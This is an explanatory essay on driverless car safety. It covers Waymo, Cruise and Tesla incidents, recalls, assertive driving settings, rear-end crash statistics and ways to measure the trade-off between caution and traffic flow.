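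The count of such incidents does not show whether they left anyone worse off. To judge that, an investigator needs to know how long each incident delayed the ambulance or fire engine, and to estimate how the delay affected the patient. The count also cannot show whether driverless cars block ambulances more often per mile than human drivers, because no public database records how often human drivers do so. One important difference is that a firefighter can shout at a human driver to move, while an empty car may need instructions from someone far away.

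A California law passed in 2024 lets police send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks traffic law, even though there is no driver to fine. The law also requires companies to direct their cars away from an area when emergency services ask them to. Both rules address particular failures, so authorities can act without waiting for the crash rate to get noticeably worse.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company said that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog. Waymo had added the confirmation step out of caution and said that it would refine the step.

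Each car's request to a worker before crossing was reasonable by itself, but a test of one car at one junction can miss the disruption that many requests cause together. If a worker can answer two requests a minute and 30 cars send them at once, the last car waits 15 minutes. This delay grows with the size of the fleet, even though the danger from a single car crossing without a request may be tiny.

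After a crash, either stopping or moving aside can be the wrong response for a driverless car. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise in San Francisco. The car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash, so the car then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about six metres. Clearing the lane normally helps traffic and reduces the risk of another crash, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

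Driverless cars sometimes break laws meant to prevent rare but severe harm. Turnbull (2026), in *Driverless cars can be unnerving, but what does Waymo's safety research say?*, lists reports from Atlanta of Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, drove into an active crime scene or stranded passengers in floodwater. The Austin school district counted around 20 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses in autumn 2025, including some after Waymo had changed its software. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December.

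Such a pass matters even if nobody is hurt. If a child steps out in front of a passing car once in 10,000 cases, 20 passes would almost certainly cause no injury, so the fault would appear in the record of violations well before it appeared in the crash record. A recall, by contrast, mainly shows that a company or regulator found a defect. For driverless cars it often means a software update, and the number of recalls depends on how hard people look for defects as well as how safe the cars are.

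### More assertive driving

In late 2025 a Waymo manager told reporters that the company had made its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that were too passive disrupted traffic. Passengers and other drivers had noticed quicker starts and more determined lane changes. In September 2025 police near San Francisco stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn.

The company's crash figures have not visibly worsened since. Its cumulative reduction in injury crashes was about 80% up to September 2025 and 82% up to June 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but Waymo also changed its software, opened new areas and added vehicles over the same period. Better sensing could have prevented more crashes while assertive driving caused a few extra, and the total would not show the two effects separately.

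Tesla lets drivers choose the driving style of its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. A person must supervise the system, so the rules for driverless cars do not apply. In 2021 Tesla offered the settings "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive". "Assertive" followed other cars more closely, changed lanes more often and could roll through stop signs.

Tesla's software let some cars pass through junctions with stop signs on every road at up to 9 km/h without stopping, under conditions that included detecting no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In February 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars to remove the feature. A full stop adds perhaps 3 seconds to a journey, and the official values of time and life would allow an added fatality risk of 1.3 in a billion to save that time. The recall did not depend on such a calculation, because traffic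 law requires a stop even when the driver sees no one.

A further recall in February 2023 covered about 363,000 Teslas whose software could make them break traffic law at junctions or respond too little to changes in the speed limit. In October 2025 Tesla introduced a faster driving style called "Mad Max", and drivers soon posted videos of cars travelling well above the speed limit. NHTSA said it was seeking information from the company and that the person behind the wheel remained responsible. That month the agency also opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the system had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

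None of this shows how much danger a faster driving style adds. Tesla does not publish crashes and miles for each setting, and even if it did, comparing their crash rates could be misleading. People who choose the "Mad Max" setting may supervise less carefully, drive at different times or use faster roads. Supervising drivers also prevent some of the crashes that the software would have caused.

A passenger who picks a faster driving style in a driverless car cannot correct the car's mistakes, and people outside the car bear part of the risk. The choice of style should therefore change only how the car drives within the legal standard. A manufacturer could let passengers choose between gentle and brisk acceleration, but the car would have to drive as well as a competent and careful driver in each setting.

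### Do caution and traffic flow conflict?

If Waymo's cars braked too readily, other drivers would hit them from behind more often. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, compared with about 22 expected for human drivers over the same distance. That is 40% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or none, and show no sign of a large increase.

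Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, 91% less often than expected. They were hit from behind six or seven times as often. For human drivers the two figures must be equal, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. The imbalance would also appear if Waymo's cars drove exactly like people but always stopped in time, so it does not prove that they brake too much.

The newer figures show a similar pattern. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the expected number (15 rather than 404), while front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it (88 rather than 169). A car can do much more to avoid a vehicle crossing its path than to avoid being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Unexpected braking may have caused some of the 88 crashes, but the totals don't show how many.

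The crash record also includes no measure of delay. Nobody publishes how long Waymo's cars wait at junctions compared with human drivers, or how much time others lose behind them, so it is unclear whether the cars delay other people in achieving their low crash rate. The cars may also slow traffic by adding empty trips, however cautiously they drive. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit of having fewer people on board.

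Better engineering would sometimes improve both safety and efficiency. For example, a car that confidently recognises a failed traffic light can avoid blocking the junction without taking a risk. But at a busy unprotected turn, accepting a shorter gap in traffic always leaves less room for error, no matter how good the sensors are.

A company could measure that trade-off by giving randomly chosen cars a slightly shorter minimum gap, within a range that both it and the regulator already consider safe. It would then compare delays, hard braking and crashes between these cars and its others on the same streets. Random assignment would rule out differences in weather, district or software version as explanations. But comparing crashes alone would take a long time. If other drivers normally hit a Waymo car from behind 0.26 times per million miles, each group would need to drive about 90 million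 miles for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

Near misses are more common than crashes, and the European Commission has proposed using them to monitor cars in service. GlobalAutoRegs describes a test of simple indicators on recorded human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision did so 83% of the time. Such indicators could show within weeks whether a more assertive setting forces others to brake. But a driverless car that reacts faster than a person may be able to follow more closely without greater danger, so researchers would first have to check that the indicators also predict crashes for driverless cars.
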